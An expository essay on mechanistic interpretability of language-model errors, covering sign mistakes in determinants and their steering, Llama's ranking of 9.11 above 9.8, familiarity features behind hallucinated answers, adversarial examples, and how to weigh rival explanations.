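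None of these experiments tested whether the models use the geometry to end lines. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. They found a helix-like curve in layer 5. Ablating its three dimensions made the model's line breaks much worse, while ablating three random dimensions had little effect. This agrees with the ablation in Haiku. Neither they nor the other two groups set out to test "@@", so the evidence for the error itself still comes from one model.

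Todd and colleagues focused more on the mistakes Llama makes without any such trick. Its line breaks miss the correct place by 13.5 characters on average, and by more when lines are long or when it has seen few earlier lines. The mechanism in Haiku suggests that long lines would cause trouble, because each of its features for larger counts covers a wider range, which makes those counts harder to distinguish. Todd and colleagues suggest that models see such values less often in training, which distorts the curve.

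If a distorted curve causes the errors, correcting the distortion should reduce them. Training a small set of extra weights to bring Llama's curve closer to a perfect helix, without training on the line breaks themselves, reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on line breaks reduced it to 4.6. But copying just the improved helix into the original model reduced it only to 12.9. The same thing happened with questions such as which month comes four months after June. Training on the internal geometry raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%, while copying in the improved geometry alone raised it only to 37.3%. The training must have changed something else that matters, so the visible distortion in the curve is not enough to explain the errors.

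## Do the same parts of a model produce its errors and its correct outputs?

The string "@@" disrupts attention heads that usually help Haiku end its lines in the right place. That error comes from the same parts of the model as the correct outputs, but researchers caused it with a specially chosen string. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) studies errors that models make without such interference.

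Their main example is a determinant, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with four rows and four columns, one method is

det(A) = a₁D₁ − a₂D₂ + a₃D₃ − a₄D₄

where a₁ to a₄ are the numbers in the top row, and each D is the determinant of the smaller grid left after deleting the top row and that number's column. In one problem the top row was −3, −4, −4, −3, and the sum should have been

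345 − 160 − 120 + 18 = 83

The language model Qwen-2.5-72B answered 323. It calculated every product correctly but subtracted the third one, −120, instead of adding it, which made the answer too large by 240. Language models have also ranked 9.11 above 9.8. Each of these errors involves a small, definite choice, which makes it easier to look for the parts of the network responsible.

### Tracing a wrong sign

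Agarwal and colleagues tested five models with public weights: Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-Small-24B, Phi-4, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B. Besides determinants, the models solved problems in *integration by parts*, which replaces one integral with another using the formula ∫u dv = uv − ∫v du. Applying the formula repeatedly nests minus signs, which are easy to lose track of. For example, a model may rewrite x²eˣ − 2(xeˣ − eˣ) as x²eˣ − 2xeˣ − 2eˣ, when the last term should be + 2eˣ.

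The researchers collected 3,253 solutions, of which 1,528 contained a sign error and 1,725 were correct. They used 1,000 to decide which layers to study and kept the other 2,253 for testing. Before scoring a model's test cases, they registered their predictions and the results that would count as success. Of the 29 predictions with a pass mark, 23 met it. Four of the six failures were near misses in Gemma. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the researchers chose the layers for their main Gemma results before or after seeing the test data.

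For each solution, they gave the model its own text again, up to the token before the sign, and measured

lead = logit of the sign it wrote − logit of the other sign

Researchers followed the lead through the network with the *logit lens*, which converts the residual stream into token scores after any layer. Among errors with a final lead of at least 2 logits, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the network in 70% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the task. Correct signs followed the same pattern, except for Gemma on determinants, where the lead peaked that late in only 36% of cases.

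The same layers also contributed most to the written sign whether it was right or wrong. In Llama, which has 80 layers, the MLPs in layers 77 and 79 strongly supported the written sign in both cases. We would expect this from the symmetry principle, and it resembles the case of the pupil whose one subtraction rule gave her both right and wrong answers.

Requiring a clear final lead excluded 377 of the 1,080 determinant errors. In Mistral, 95% of the remaining errors peaked late, but only 52% of all the determinant errors in its test set did. The excluded cases also suggest that replaying a solution did not always recreate the conditions in which the model had made its mistake. The models always wrote their top-scoring token, so the sign they wrote should have been ahead every time, but in Gemma it was ahead in only 66 of the 126 determinant errors in the test set.

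### Stamps and amplifiers

Agarwal and colleagues describe two ways a late layer can affect the sign. A *stamp* pushes towards minus whichever sign the model writes, while an *amplifier* supports whichever sign is already ahead. Layer 75 in Qwen and layer 79 in Llama are clear examples. The table shows each layer's average contribution, in logits, to the sign the model wrote in determinants. A negative number means the layer pushed towards the other sign.

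| Layer | Wrong plus | Correct plus | Wrong minus | Correct minus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 75 | −0.72 | −1.02 | +1.74 | +1.72 |
| Llama, layer 79 | +2.99 | +3.38 | +1.13 | +2.76 |

Layer 75 pushes towards minus when Qwen wrongly writes a plus, but it pushes at least as hard when plus is right, so it doesn't seem to be correcting the mistake. Qwen still gets some pluses right because another layer, 77, pushes towards plus. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Qwen makes errors when nothing counteracts its tendency to write minus.

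Part of this habit predates Qwen's training as a chatbot. Before that training, layer 78 already pushed towards minus by 3.44 logits in short arithmetic texts containing a minus and by 1.23 in texts containing a plus. Chat training raised these figures to 4.82 and 1.99 on the same texts. The researchers suggest that the habit comes from mathematical writing, in which people write "−67" but hardly ever "+67". This explanation is plausible, but they did not count the signs in any training data. It also fits Gemma less well, since Gemma wrote a wrong plus more often than a wrong minus.

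A layer that contributes to both errors and correct answers may not do the same thing in each. In determinant calculations, Gemma's layer 58 pushes towards minus when Gemma wrongly writes a plus, but towards plus when Gemma correctly writes one. The layer also pushes towards minus when Gemma wrongly writes a minus, so it doesn't simply favour the right answer.

### Removing minuses, right and wrong

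If these layers give a wrong sign its lead, changing their output should change the sign. Agarwal and colleagues took the direction that raises the score of minus relative to plus and reduced the layers' output along it. If h is a layer's output and d is a vector of length 1 in that direction, then

new output = h − α(h · d)d

Setting α to 1 removes the layer's push along d. Setting it to 3 reverses the push and doubles it. Suppose the steered layers contribute 3 logits to a wrong minus and the rest of the network contributes 2, so minus leads plus by 5. If nothing else in the network reacts, α = 1 lowers the lead to 2, and the model still writes minus. With α = 3, the steered layers contribute −6, so the lead becomes −4 and the model writes plus.

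The researchers steered two layers in each model. These are the results for α = 3, including the cases they had used to choose the layers:

| Model | Wrong minuses changed: determinants | Wrong minuses changed: integration | Correct minuses changed: determinants | Correct minuses changed: integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 33 of 84 | 33 of 61 | 74 of 126 | 64 of 175 |
| Mistral | 62 of 185 | 69 of 91 | 92 of 147 | 86 of 114 |
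| Phi-4 | 6 of 173 | 4 of 108 | 2 of 176 | 0 of 130 |
| Llama | 42 of 121 | 21 of 26 | 131 of 138 | 24 of 24 |
| Qwen | 11 of 39 | 13 of 35 | 66 of 159 | 0 of 50 |

Steering worked best on Llama's integration problems, where it changed 13 of the 14 wrong minuses in the test set. A random direction of the same size changed only 1 of the 923 wrong minuses across all models and tasks, so the effect depended on the direction, not just on disturbing the network.

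But steering also changed all 24 of Llama's correct minuses in integration problems (only one of the 24 was in the test set) and nearly all of its correct minuses in determinant problems. The direction separates minus from plus but doesn't separate wrong minuses from correct ones, so using it to fix Llama's errors would also make many of its correct answers wrong.

Another experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers replaced a layer's activity during an error with its average activity during correct solutions, and this corrected almost none of the errors. We would expect this if the layer was already working as usual when the error occurred.

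Some of the counts reflect mistakes in the data. There are only two signs, so changing a wrong one should always correct it. Yet 9 of the 42 changes in Llama's determinants turned a correct minus into a wrong plus, so some of the signs recorded as errors must have been correct.

### Why Phi-4 hardly changed

Phi-4 had some of the most consistently late signs, with 97% of its clear determinant errors and all of its clear integration errors peaking in the last quarter of the network. The researchers could therefore locate its decisions at least as well as those of the other models, but steering changed very few of them. They conclude that locating a decision does not guarantee that steering can change it.

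In Phi-4's determinant errors, the wrong sign led the right one by a median of 17.8 logits, which makes it about 54 million times as probable. About fifteen layers contribute to that lead. If the steered layers contribute 3 logits and the others 15, steering with α = 3 lowers the lead from 18 to 9, and Phi-4 still writes the wrong sign.

Counting changed signs therefore makes Phi-4 look less responsive than it is. Steering lowered the lead of its incorrect minus signs in determinants by an average of 8.8 logits, compared with 4.5 in Llama. Llama's signs changed more often because many started with much smaller leads.

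Agarwal and colleagues also propose that stamps are easier to steer than amplifiers, but their own results don't support this. On both tasks, steering changed a larger share of wrong minuses in Llama, which has the clearest amplifier, than in Qwen, which has the clearest stamp.

Small leads would identify errors fairly well in Llama's determinants, where the median final lead was about 26 logits for correct signs and 7 for errors. In Phi-4 and Qwen, however, the median lead peaked higher for errors than for correct signs, so treating a large lead as evidence of correctness would mislead us about those two models.

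### Recognizing a name without knowing the answer

A sign error occurs in the middle of a calculation, where the model has to write one sign or the other, but a model asked a factual question can also decline to answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku either answers or declines. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologized and said it could find no record of him, but when asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball".

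The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that promote an apology and are active by default when a user asks Haiku something. Features for familiar people and subjects suppress them. When the researchers artificially activated these familiarity features in the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they inhibited the familiarity features in the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes gave answers such as "Underspecified".

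The same suppression can also lead to a false answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several of the features that had suppressed the apology for Jordan were active again, though more weakly. When the researchers inhibited these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors.

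This explains why Haiku named a paper instead of declining, but not why it named a wrong one. If it had produced the title of a paper that Karpathy did write, the same features would presumably have allowed that answer too. They respond to a familiar person, and Haiku can be familiar with Karpathy without knowing the title of a paper he wrote. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku chose the title by making a plausible guess from its knowledge that Karpathy works on deep learning.

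"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes the mechanism as a partial explanation. The method gave satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they chose the published examples from these successes. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, although it should have been if a simple version of the explanation were right.

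In *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) conclude more broadly that a model's internal states reflect patterns of knowledge recall, not truthfulness. If they are right, a false answer built from what Haiku has learned about Karpathy could involve much the same internal activity as a true one. A detector trained on that activity might then catch an invented answer about Batkin but miss the false one about Karpathy.

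### Mistakes that begin before the first step

Some mistakes, however, are visible early. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small GPT-2-style models on artificial school math problems, such as working out how many backpacks a school has from a list of relations between classrooms and bags. The problems mention quantities that aren't needed for the answer, and the training solutions never calculate them. Because the researchers generated the problems, they knew which steps each one required.

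They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads information from a network's internal activity, to tell whether a given quantity was necessary. They applied it after the question, before the model had written any of its solution. On the longest problems, which needed more steps than any in the training data, the probe classified 92% of quantities correctly. But of the 1,566 unnecessary quantities that the model went on to calculate, the probe classified only 370 correctly. It classified the other 1,196 as necessary, which suggests that the model had already planned to calculate them.

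These steps occurred in solutions that were otherwise correct. For solutions with real errors, the evidence is less decisive. Just before the first faulty step in the longest problems, the probe wrongly classified the quantity as necessary and ready to calculate in 354 of 671 cases (about 53%), compared with an error rate of under 2% for all quantities. So only about half of these errors matched something the probe could detect.

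Even then, the probe detects that the model plans a step, not that the step is an error. Ye and colleagues could tell the step was unnecessary only because they knew the structure of the problem.

The probe results are correlations, so they don't show that the mistaken plan causes the mistaken step. A better test would change the activity that the probe reads and see whether the model then omits the mistaken step. If it does, the explanation would resemble the one for sign errors. The model would use one planning process for both good and bad solutions, and investigators would still have to find out why the plan sometimes includes the wrong quantities.

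### Adversarial examples and artefacts

A similar question arose earlier in image recognition. *Adversarial examples* are images that someone has altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network misclassify them. The network may label a photograph of a dog as a cat. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the alterations contain patterns that people can't see but that do help to distinguish dogs from cats, so the errors aren't mere glitches.

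They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training image until a network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, and then labelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original images gave 95.3%.

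In a stricter version, they labeled every altered photograph as the next class in a fixed order. A network that learned only from what people can see would then label the test photographs wrongly almost every time. The new network still got 43.7% right, so it must have learned something useful from the alterations. On this account, a network that mistakenly labels a picture "cat" can be relying on the same patterns it uses for many of its correct "cat" labels. The label is a mistake because we classify the picture by the animal we see in it.

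This doesn't hold for every adversarial example. In a reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that did not fool other networks, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about ordinary images.

In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) asked whether the predictive patterns in some adversarial examples are real properties of the things in the images or artefacts of the way networks process them. Lens flare is a similar artefact in photography. Its bright spots aren't in the scene, but a photographer who knows how lenses scatter light can use them to work out where the sun was. Predictive success therefore doesn't show which kind a pattern is. We also need a theory of how an artefact arises and when we can rely on it.

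Later work gives some support to the idea that these patterns are artefacts. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that the patterns were much less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of an image, and concluded that they are more like shortcuts tied to one method of training. This makes it less likely that the network has discovered something about cats that people had overlooked, but it doesn't supply the general theory Buckner wanted.

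### Why the third sign?

A shared mechanism can explain why a kind of error recurs and why repairing it damages correct answers. Qwen's stamps make a wrong minus sign more likely in any determinant, but Qwen still got 133 of its 675 determinants right. An explanation of why it answered 323 in this one must also include something that differed from the cases it got right.

Agarwal and colleagues traced the case layer by layer. The minus was ahead by 4.8 logits before any layer had run, because Qwen's representation of the preceding token, a closing bracket, favours it. The lead disappeared in the middle of the network and returned for good only near the end, where the stamps are. But the same token precedes the sign in 230 of Qwen's 288 determinant cases in the test set, and the initial lead towards minus averaged 4.8 logits for both errors and correct answers, so an investigator could not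 tell from this lead alone that the answer was wrong.

The researchers' account of Qwen suggests that the layers opposing the stamps pushed too weakly in this case, but we would still want to know why. Even more remains to be explained in Llama, because an amplifier needs something earlier in the network to favour one of the signs.

An error made in an earlier layer might not be visible in the middle of the network, although Agarwal and colleagues argue that it would be. The logit lens measures how strongly the residual stream favours the token for plus or minus, and a network with an incorrect column count might not favour either until a later layer used the count. The ablations don't rule out an earlier error either. Removing any one attention head had little effect, but the researchers tested only 5 to 12 heads individually in each model, mostly in the last few layers.

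The second and third numbers in the top row of the grid are both −4, and Qwen wrote "− (−4)" for both, so it may have copied the phrase it had just written. Someone could test this by changing the third number to 2 and asking Qwen again. If it then wrote a plus, the repeated number would help to explain the error. If it still wrote a minus, losing count of the columns would be a more likely explanation.

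## What if one error has several mechanistic explanations?

Copying a phrase and losing count of the columns are rival explanations of Qwen's wrong sign, since either alone would produce it. Researchers have also offered several explanations of a better-known error, the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Two concern Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in July 2024, and a third concerns its close relative Llama 3 8B. It isn't obvious whether these explanations are also rivals.

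These models are old by the standards of 2026, and larger ones do better on similar questions. In a related test, *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) asked models to compare numbers in different notations. Open models with 7 to 8 billion weights got between 50% (chance) and 70% right, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from 2025, got over 92%. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, writes that state-of-the-art models still frequently make mistakes like ranking 9.11 above 9.9. But the works Ni cites there date from 2023 and 2024, so the claim may not hold for the newest models.

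### Neurons for Bible verses

In October 2024, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, presented *Monitor*, a tool that shows which of a model's neurons respond to a piece of text. When they asked Llama whether 9.8 or 9.11 is larger, they found active neurons that seemed to respond to Bible verses, dates and phone versions. Llama may therefore say 9.11 is larger because it treats the numbers like verses or dates, since verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8 and September 11 comes after September 8.

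Over 1,280 comparisons, Llama gave the right answer 55% of the time. When the researchers set 500 of the Bible-verse neurons to zero, its accuracy rose to 76%, or about 270 more right answers. Zeroing random neurons made no such difference, so the improvement didn't come from just disturbing the network. Zeroing the Bible-verse neurons together with the other groups gave 77% according to the report's text and 79% according to its table. The other groups added little, so they may do much the same thing as the Bible-verse neurons. Many of the remaining errors probably have another cause.

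The researchers also considered a less specific explanation, that these neurons simply interfere with the model's computation. Zeroing random neurons is a poor test of this, because they are probably less active on these questions, and zeroing an inactive neuron changes nothing. A better comparison would use 500 neurons that are equally active but unrelated to verses, dates or versions.

It is also uncertain what the "Bible-verse" neurons respond to. Their labels come from a database in which another language model described every neuron in Llama. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* that these descriptions are about as good as a human expert's on automated measures. But a description can fit the examples and still be too narrow. A neuron that responds to "John 3:16" might respond to any two numbers separated by a punctuation mark, in which case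 the Bible would have little to do with the error.

### Layer 10 and the form of the question

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) found that Llama's answer depends on the question's format. Llama correctly chose 9.8 when "Answer:" followed the question, but chose 9.11 when "Q:" came before the question and "A:" after it. It also nearly always chose 9.11 in Meta's chat format. The numbers were the same in each format, so they can't explain the difference.

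Sandoval then copied the output of the attention heads in layer 10 of the model's 32 layers from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one, and Llama answered correctly. Copying in the opposite direction turned the right answer into the wrong one, while copying from layer 9 or 11 did not correct the error. The fact that copying changed the answer in both directions is the best evidence that layer 10 carries the effect of the format.

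Sandoval also tested and rejected a simpler explanation, that tokens such as "Q:" crowd out the numbers. These tokens accounted for 75.6% of the attention output in layer 10 in the failing format, compared with 59.4% in the working format, but setting their share anywhere from 40% to 60% had no effect on the error.

The evidence is much weaker than the paper's figures make it look. Sandoval reports that the repair worked in 1,000 out of 1,000 trials, but ran them at *temperature* 0, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token. The same question then gets the same answer every time, so a thousand trials provide hardly more evidence than one. An appendix gives error rates of 85% and 95% for some models after ten runs each, but ten runs can only produce multiples of 10%.

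Sandoval tried only five pairs of numbers. Llama made the error on two of them (9.8 and 9.11, and 10.9 and 10.11), and the repair worked only on the first. Sandoval still describes four of the five pairs as successes, and suggests that the second repair failed because Llama divides two-digit numbers into tokens differently. But Llama's tokenizer has a single token for every whole number up to 999, so "9" and "10" are both one token.

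The paper's title refers to its most surprising claim, that any eight of the sixteen even-numbered heads in layer 10 are enough for the repair and that odd-numbered heads are useless. Elsewhere the paper states that the repair needs all 32 heads. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their numbering doesn't affect the calculation, and it is hard to see why training would give one job to all the even-numbered ones. Sandoval describes testing every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads, 50 times each. That would take about 6.5 million runs, or more than 360 a second for the five hours of computing the paper reports.

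Anyone with a copy of Llama can ask the question in both formats and check whether the answer changes. The claim about even-numbered heads needs independent replication before we can use it to explain the error.

### Numbers as digits

The third explanation concerns how models represent numbers. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, noticed that Llama 3 8B's wrong answers to addition problems are often numerically far from the right answer but differ from it in only one digit. For example, the sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and the model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834.

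They found a similar pattern when the model had to choose the larger of two whole numbers that differed in one digit. It was wrong 6% of the time when the units differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed. A model that compared the numbers' values imprecisely should have made most of its mistakes when the units differed, because 121 is much closer to 122 than to 921.

Levy and Geva then trained probes to read each digit as a position on a circle, like an hour on a clock face with ten hours. A digit t has the position

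(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

In Llama 3 8B, these probes recovered every digit of a number about 91% of the time, while a single probe for the whole number succeeded less than 1% of the time. To test whether the model uses the digits, the researchers moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should change it by 5, for example turning 375 into 325. The model produced exactly the intended number only 10% to 15% of the time and came close about half the time. Replacing the number at random would succeed 0.1% of the time, so the digits affect the output, but the model may also store the number in other ways.

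This work covers only whole numbers and doesn't by itself explain the error with decimals. A model that stores 9.8 and 9.11 digit by digit has enough information to compare them correctly, since 8 tenths is more than 1 tenth. To get the wrong answer, it must also treat the digits after the point as a whole number, so that the first 1 in 11 counts as a ten. A model that stored values instead of digits could make the same mistake by comparing 11 with 8.

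Tokenization might supply the missing step, since Llama receives "11" as a single token and Ni attributes the error to the way tokenizers divide numbers. But a model can make the error without a token for 11. Qwen2.5-7B's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, yet an example in *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) shows the model reasoning that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. That written reasoning may not reflect what caused the error, but the model still made it.

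### Which comparisons should go wrong?

If Llama reads the digits after the point as a whole number, or orders decimals like verses, it should also get other pairs wrong. A simpler possibility is that it chooses the second number regardless of its value. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* found that Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always did this. The table compares both rules with the answers Sandoval reports for the "Q:" and "A:" format.

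| Numbers, in order | Digits after the point read as a whole number | Second number always chosen | Llama's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8, 9.11 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 8.7, 8.12 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 7.85, 7.9 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 3.4, 3.25 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 10.9, 10.11 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The whole-number rule fails on three of the five pairs, and the second-number rule fails on two. Llama made the error only when one of the numbers ended in .11. The association with September 11 might explain the error with 9.11, but it doesn't obviously explain the one with 10.11. Five questions are too few to show that 11 is special, and it would be easy to ask Llama about hundreds of pairs in both orders.

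### Do the explanations compete?

In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, the philosopher Petri Ylikoski (2009) recommends putting a question in contrastive form ("why this rather than that?") before comparing answers to it, because explanations that seem to compete often address different aspects of the same thing. That is largely true here. Sandoval's experiments address why Llama answers 9.11 in one format but 9.8 in another. Transluce's experiments address why it chooses the wrong number rather than the right one over many comparisons. Levy and Geva explain why a model's numerical errors tend to affect a single digit rather than land close to the right answer.

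All three could therefore be right. The "Q:" might trigger the error by changing what the heads in layer 10 pass on. This might activate the verse neurons in later layers, which might in turn lead the model to treat the digits after the point as a whole number. (Why a model would have such neurons at all is a question about its training text.)

To test whether the format affects the answer through those neurons, a researcher could first repeat Sandoval's repair by copying the attention output in layer 10, and check whether the verse neurons in later layers became less active. She would then repeat the repair while holding these neurons at the levels they had in the failing run. If Llama went back to answering 9.11, the format would be acting through the verse neurons. If it still answered 9.8, the format would be affecting the answer in another way, and the two repairs would work on different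 causes.

Sandoval compared the activity of ten neurons that respond to "9.11" in the working format and the chat format. Eight were more active in the chat format by 0.06 or 0.07, and the most active one rose only from 1.68 to 1.80. This doesn't suggest that the format affects such neurons much, but ten is a small sample, and some are in layers before layer 10.

Transluce's two hypotheses compete, and a different test would separate them. Ordering 9.3 and 9.8 as Bible verses gives the right answer. If the neurons cause errors by making the model order numbers this way, zeroing them shouldn't help with such pairs and might even hurt. If they merely distract the model, zeroing them should help with these pairs too. The test would need to measure accuracy on these pairs separately, because a single figure for all pairs can't distinguish the two hypotheses.

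### What a repair shows

The easiest way to fix Llama's answer is to remove the "Q:" and write "Answer:" after the question. This works at least as well as copying the output of layer 10, but it doesn't require understanding the error, just as looking at the moon through a paper tube removes the moon illusion without requiring the viewer to know its cause.

A successful repair shows that the altered part can affect the answer. It doesn't show what the part normally does, as Hu and colleagues pointed out about ablation, or that the part was working abnormally. If an error results from a chain of causes, interrupting any link may remove it, so Transluce and Sandoval could both have repaired the model without either finding where the mistake begins. A repair can also move the model toward the right answer by changing a part that didn't cause the error.

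How researchers found the repair also matters. Sandoval tried copying attention output in layers 4 to 30, and only layer 10 worked. Someone who tries many changes on one question has a fair chance of flipping the answer, especially when there are only two possible answers. The same repair would be much better evidence for a theory that had predicted layer 10 in advance.

A net improvement can also hide new errors. The rise from 55% to 76% could mean that zeroing the neurons corrected about 270 answers and spoiled none, or that it corrected 400 and spoiled 130. In the second case, the neurons would also be helping with many comparisons, so it would be wrong to explain them only as a source of error.

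A reader's comment on *Introducing Transluce*, a letter from the laboratory's founders, describes a repair of the same kind. When asked how many "rs" there are in "berry", Llama answered zero. The reader found active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the reader suppressed them, Llama correctly answered two. If confusion with rupees caused the error, suppressing the same neurons should not help Llama count the letter b in "rabbit". The repair alone doesn't test this. If suppressing them did help, rupees would probably have nothing to do with the error.

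### The illusion of depth

Ylikoski treats repair as a sign of understanding. Like Grimm, he ties understanding to knowing what would happen if things were different, and he adds that the more kinds of failure someone can repair, the better she understands how the thing works. A mechanic who can fix only one fault in one car may have memorized a trick, and a method that corrects the comparison of 9.8 and 9.11 but not of 10.9 and 10.11 repairs a very narrow range of errors.

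Like de Regt, he separates understanding from the feeling of understanding, which tells us when we can stop looking for an explanation. Keil found that people overrate their understanding of things like helicopters in experiments he ran with another psychologist, Leonid Rozenblit. Participants rated how well they understood various devices, then tried to explain in detail how the devices worked. They rated their original understanding again after giving an explanation, after answering an expert's questions and after reading an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell sharply, and many were surprised at how little they knew. They judged their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories much more accurately. Keil calls the error an *illusion of depth*.

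Ylikoski suspects that scientists have the same illusion about their own subjects, though he found little research that tests this directly. One of his reasons is that Keil's participants could compare their explanations with an expert's, but scientists working on an open question have no correct explanation to compare theirs with. People who study language models are in the same position as these scientists.

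He lists seven possible sources of the illusion, and several are easy to find in work on Llama's error. One is circular reasoning. Sandoval lists network features with labels such as "length confusion" and "error blocker". Saying that the model answered wrongly because a feature blocked the correction only describes the error again, unless we can say what the feature does without mentioning the error.

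Another source is the belief that every new fact about the causes of something adds to our explanation of it. Sandoval reports that at layer 25 the probability of the token "9" was much higher in the working format than in the failing one, and concludes that the model commits to the right answer there. But "9" is the first token of both 9.8 and 9.11, so the measurement, even if it is correct, can't show which of the two numbers the model will output.

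A third source is that we tend not to question outputs we expected. Most of the attention has gone to Llama's error on 9.8 and 9.11, and hardly any to its correct answer on 8.7 and 8.12. If Llama makes the error because it compares 11 with 8, it should also compare 12 with 7 and say that 8.12 is larger. It doesn't, so the correct answer is better evidence about this explanation than the error is.

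As a remedy, Ylikoski suggests making explanations more explicit by trying to write them as deductive arguments. Not all explanations are deductions, but the attempt exposes missing assumptions. "The model stores numbers as separate digits, so it ranks 9.11 above 9.8" looks reasonable until we try to derive the ranking from the way the numbers are stored. Ylikoski acknowledges that the method won't reliably catch a circular argument and can't stop someone from filling a gap with a vague term such as "a different computational mode".

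### Choosing between explanations

Sometimes two explanations conflict. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) mention two groups of researchers who studied how the same model performed the same mathematical task and described mechanisms that could not both be right, though both explanations had seemed valid. For such cases, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose comparing the explanations' *virtues*, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

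Their list has more than a dozen entries, but they consider three the most important for choosing. An explanation should be simple. It should be *fruitful*, meaning that it correctly predicts results that were not available when somebody proposed it. And it should be *hard to vary*, so that no small change would make it better. They measure this with

log P(data | E) − k(E)

where the first term is higher the more probable the explanation E makes the results, and k(E) is the complexity of E. An explanation is hard to vary if every slightly different version of it has a lower score.

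The five pairs of numbers show how this works. Suppose that the whole-number rule gives a 95% chance of a wrong answer for each pair. Llama gave two wrong answers and three right ones, and the rule makes this result very improbable:

0.95² × 0.05³ ≈ 0.00011

Suppose we add the condition that the rule applies only when one of the numbers ends in .11, and that Llama has a 95% chance of answering correctly otherwise. The probability of the same result becomes 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, which raises the first term by about 12.7 bits (using logarithms to base 2). Picking out 11 from the 90 two-digit numbers adds about 6.5 bits of complexity. The new version therefore scores higher even if stating the condition takes a few more bits, which means the original rule was easy to vary.

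This doesn't make the new version a good explanation. We chose the condition after seeing the answers, and it isn't a mechanistic explanation because it gives no reason why 11 should matter. We also won't know whether it is fruitful until someone tries new pairs. The score depends on how we measure complexity, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on a measure of simplicity for neural networks. The virtues can also conflict, as when a more accurate explanation is more complicated, and the framework doesn't specify how to weigh them.

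Several explanations of one error are still useful for finding a better one. Bible verses, dates and phone versions are three separate explanations of the same mistake, and each seems to have been suggested by whichever neurons happened to be active. A simpler explanation would be that Llama confuses decimals with things that people number in sequence. This covers all three groups and also predicts that neurons for numbered sections of laws or manuals should contribute to the error, while equally active neurons for prices or temperatures should not.

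Even this version would wrongly predict that Llama ranks 8.12 above 8.7. Before looking for more neurons, researchers could ask Llama whether 6.5 is larger than 6.11 and whether 6.5 is larger than 6.12. If Llama got only the first question wrong, they would have to explain what is special about 11. If it got both wrong, they would instead have to explain why it compares 8.7 and 8.12 correctly.

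## What is left to explain when a model repeats an error from its training data?

People hardly ever write that the decimal 9.11 is larger than 9.8, so Llama probably didn't copy that error from anyone. Other errors come directly from the training text. When researchers asked the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, what happens if you smash a mirror, it answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

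Training adjusts a model's weights so that it gives a higher probability to the words that come next in the training text. Many people have written that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck, so a model that predicts these words has done what its training rewards. Its answer is correct by the standard of the training data, so there is an error to explain only if we judge the answer by whether it is true.

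An *inherited error* is a false output that a model produces because its training data contained the same falsehood. Finding the falsehood in the data does not explain why people wrote it, how the model learned and stored it, or why the model repeats it when the data also contain the truth.

### A phrase with no meaning

Scanning electron microscopy is a standard way of imaging very small structures. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" appears in about two dozen scientific papers, though no such technique exists. According to Retraction Watch (2025), a website that reports on withdrawn and suspect papers, a Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a paper about removing ibuprofen from waste water and commented on it in November 2022. He told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers. Magazinov found more examples, most with authors from Iran.

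Magazinov suggested that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a two-column article from 1959. The word "vegetative" appears in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, so software that read straight across the page would join them. He speculated that a language model had learned the phrase from the scan and used it in text that a network of fraudsters then copied.

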